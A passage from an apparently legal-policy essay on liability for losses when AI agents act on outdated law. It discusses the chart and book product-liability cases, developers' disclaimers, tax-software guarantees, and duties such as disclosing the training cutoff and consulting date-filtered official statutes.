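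*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is closer to outdated law because the error came from the state. After a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska, Jeppesen argued that its chart merely reproduced an approach procedure that the federal aviation authority had issued. The same appeals court still held Jeppesen liable because it had converted the government's text into its own chart and sold it as complete. By this reasoning, a developer whose agent turns a regulator's faulty page into actions couldn't simply blame the regulator.

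In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people consulted an encyclopedia of mushrooms, then picked and ate wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It feared that a different ruling would deter authors from publishing. It distinguished charts from books by comparing a chart to a compass, which people use directly, and a book to instructions for using a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

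A language model resembles the encyclopedia when it explains tenancy law to a landlord, and the compass when it sends the letter itself. A federal court in Florida made a related distinction in May 2025, when it allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app, but not the ideas that its characters expressed. An outdated-law error involves both, because the old rule is an idea and the lack of any step that checks whether it is still in force is a feature of the design. A claimant would do better to base the claim on the missing check.

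People died in both chart cases, but American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. A landlord who only lost money would therefore probably have to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, even if he persuaded a court that his AI agent was a product.

New York's highest court considered such a claim in *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender* (2021). The defendant published an annual handbook of landlord and tenant law. A law firm and other buyers sued, partly under the state's law against deceptive business practices. They complained that the handbook's text of the rent regulations was incomplete and in places wrong, although the publisher had presented it as a reliable compilation. The court accepted that this law could protect professional buyers of a legal handbook, but it dismissed the claim. The publisher's terms of sale stated that it did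 not guarantee the contents were accurate or current, so the court found that it had not materially misled the buyers.

That result is easier to defend when the readers are lawyers, who know that handbooks contain mistakes and can check the official text. An agent's user may never see the rule the agent applied, and so can't check it. Still, *Himmelstein* gives a developer with a clear disclaimer a strong position in a dispute about money, at least in New York.

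### What companies promise

Developers' contracts contain such disclaimers. In their 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI warned users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice, and Anthropic warned them not to rely on an output or an agent's action without independently confirming it. Both companies capped their liability to consumers at $100 or the customer's recent fees, whichever was greater. OpenAI's usage policies also barred customers from providing tailored legal advice without involving a licensed professional.

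These terms require the customer to check the output, which is reasonable when he asks a question and reads the answer. It makes less sense for an agent that sends fifty letters a day, because a customer who checked each letter independently would have little reason to buy the agent.

Developers are more ambitious in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 holds Claude to the standards of a conscientious professional, which include following relevant laws and knowing the limits of one's expertise. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited models from engaging in illegal activity. OpenAI reorganized that document in October 2026 and put faithfulness to human intent first, within firm limits that the company sets. A model that met Anthropic's standard would look up a statute that might have changed. But these documents describe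 the developers' aims, and a customer could hardly enforce them as a guarantee. In Europe they might count among the public statements that shape what a consumer can expect.

Some tax software companies promise more. Intuit guarantees TurboTax's calculations and pays any penalty and interest caused by a calculation error. H&R Block offers a similar guarantee for its software, up to $10,000. Neither pays the tax itself, which the customer would have owed anyway. Under such a guarantee, the couple in Nevada might have recovered their $1,600 in penalties, but only if they had proved that TurboTax made the error, which they couldn't do in court.

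These guarantees cover a narrow product. The company knows which country's tax law applies and which year the return is for, and it revises the program before each filing season. The large legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, cover far more law, and lawyers pay a good deal for current content, but the databases' standard terms generally disclaim any warranty of accuracy. If companies whose main business is providing current law won't guarantee its accuracy, developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to do so voluntarily.

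### A full guarantee or smaller duties

A legislature could require developers to pay for every loss their agents cause by relying on outdated law. In the earlier example of 10,000 tasks, a developer under this rule would connect its agents to current law at once, because doing so would reduce its total cost from $1.20 to $0.50 per task. This incentive is the best argument for such a guarantee. Another advantage is that no one would have to decide what a careful developer would have done.

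The main difficulty, which the average doesn't show, is that the losses would come all at once. If an agent misses one new ban and 100,000 shops each pay a $200 fine, the developer owes $20 million. Customers in heavily regulated trades would also cost the developer far more than those who use the agent to book restaurants, but it might have to charge them the same. And a shopkeeper who knew the developer would pay his fines would have less reason to read about his own trade.

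Insurance might spread the cost of errors, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce them. Lawfare reports the argument that liability makes insured developers more careful only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help lower it. Insurers seem to have done neither very well for cybersecurity. They would have even less data here, since nobody has figures on how often agents act on outdated law.

Smaller duties avoid most of these problems. They also allow a legislature to give each task to whoever can do it most cheaply.

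| Duty | Who can do it most cheaply | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the knowledge cutoff | Developer | Users who never see the notice |
| Look up the law before acting | Developer builds and trains, deployer leaves it on | Tasks with no visible legal question, outdated pages |
| Use date-filtered sources | State publishes, developer or deployer connects | Wrong choice of date, overlooked transitional clauses |
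| Stop when unsure | Developer trains, deployer decides which acts need approval | Errors the agent makes with confidence |

Disclosing a model's training cutoff takes little effort, so there is little reason not to require it. Only the developer knows what it trained the model on, and Anthropic already publishes two dates for each model. On its own, a notice mainly helps the developer in court. It would do more good if software could also read it, because a deployer's program could then compare the cutoff with today's date and require a search whenever the gap exceeded, say, three months.

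The developer has to train the model to recognize when it needs to look up the law, such as when an order for a toy raises a question of product safety law. A deployer such as a property manager can switch on a search tool but can't easily teach the model this, whereas a developer can train it once for every customer. The deployer then has to leave the tool on and pay for its use.

Retraining is a poor way to meet a duty to stay current, because it can make a model worse at judging past events. Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, a system that avoids this by leaving the main model unchanged and adding small trained modules as the language of the law shifts. Even LexTempus reacts only after new texts have entered the training data, whereas updating a database only requires someone to add the new text.

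Maintaining that database is mostly a job for the state, which knows of every amendment first. Germany lacks the official archive of past statutes that Prior and colleagues needed for their experiments. If developers each had to consolidate German law themselves, they would duplicate work and make different mistakes. France publishes its consolidated codes as open data, with the dates each version was in force. A state that does this could reasonably require agents to consult the official version before acting. Where a state does not, a strict duty on developers would partly punish them for the state's omission.

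An official archive would have to include court decisions and local ordinances, and the agent would still need to know which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could work this out from location data, information about the user and the terms of the contract. Often the deployer can just tell the agent. The shopkeeper knows where his shop is and where he ships, so making the developer infer this would be wasteful.

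The duty to stop when unsure is the weakest of these duties unless the deployer lists the acts that always need a check, such as ending a tenancy or selling a new line of goods.

On balance, the smaller duties suit general-purpose models better than a full guarantee. But a company that sells an agent for one defined legal job, such as tenancy letters in Germany, has chosen its field, has a manageable number of statutes to follow and probably advertises that its product is up to date. It seems fair to demand from such a company a guarantee like Intuit's, which covers penalties and similar costs up to a limit.

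### The developer's position in the landlord's case

The tenant who moves out because of the agent's letter has no contract with the developer. Product liability probably won't help him either, because he has lost a home and some money but suffered no injury or property damage. If losing the flat made him ill, and a doctor could confirm it, he would have a kind of damage that product liability covers. He would still have to show that the wrong rule in the letter made the agent unsafe, and the developer would argue that the letter was information.

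The landlord does have a contract with the developer if he subscribed directly. If he has to compensate the tenant and wants the developer to reimburse him, his case depends mostly on what he bought. Suppose it was a general assistant with a published cutoff of November 2024. The developer can argue that he used it in February 2025 for a rule that had changed in January. The landlord can reasonably reply that the German legislature had published the amendment at the end of October 2024, so he could have supposed that a model trained on data up to November would know about it. A cutoff date alone doesn't tell a user that a model has learned the newest laws least well.

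If he bought a product advertised for tenancy law, he has a much stronger claim, and as a consumer he may be entitled to updates. The $100 limit might also be unenforceable, because German law doesn't allow standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. He would have to show that selling a tenancy-law agent without access to the current Civil Code was grossly negligent. He could at least argue this, because models did much better in the German experiments when they could consult statutes with dates attached.

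A property manager who deploys the agent for many landlords is a business customer with fewer protections, but he is also the person most likely to negotiate. He could pay the developer or a specialist supplier for a promise to load amendments to the Civil Code before they take effect.

### The developer's position in the shop's case

The EU directive doesn't cover the shopkeeper's fine, the rules on consumer updates don't apply to him, and his contract probably limits the developer's liability to roughly what he paid for the service. Even without that limit, courts in many countries are reluctant to let a person convicted of an offence pass on the fine, since this would defeat the punishment. He might recover other losses, such as the cost of taking the goods back, if the supplier had promised an agent that complies with retail law.

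The developer is unlikely to be guilty of the sale itself. It didn't choose the product, and may not have known on the day of the sale that the shop existed. Its position changes if the regulator writes to say that its agents are selling the banned product in thousands of shops. The developer then knows of a specific problem and can probably stop it overnight with one change to the agents' instructions, whereas the regulator would have to reach each shop separately. If the product is dangerous, these facts come close to meeting the American conditions for a duty to warn, and a developer that did nothing for weeks would find it hard to argue that it had been careful.

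The product might be a toy that the legislature banned because children had choked on it. If the agent sold one on the fifteenth and it injured a child, the child's claim would be for personal injury, which the EU directive covers. The obvious defendant is the toy's manufacturer, but the family could also sue the agent's developer, arguing that an agent that keeps selling a toy after a safety ban lacks an update necessary to maintain safety. The developer would reply that the toy caused the harm and that the agent was built to run a shop, not to protect children. A court might well agree. If the court disagreed, the developer could not rely on its disclaimer. It would also have trouble arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect, because the ban was public and date-filtered retrieval was already known to work.
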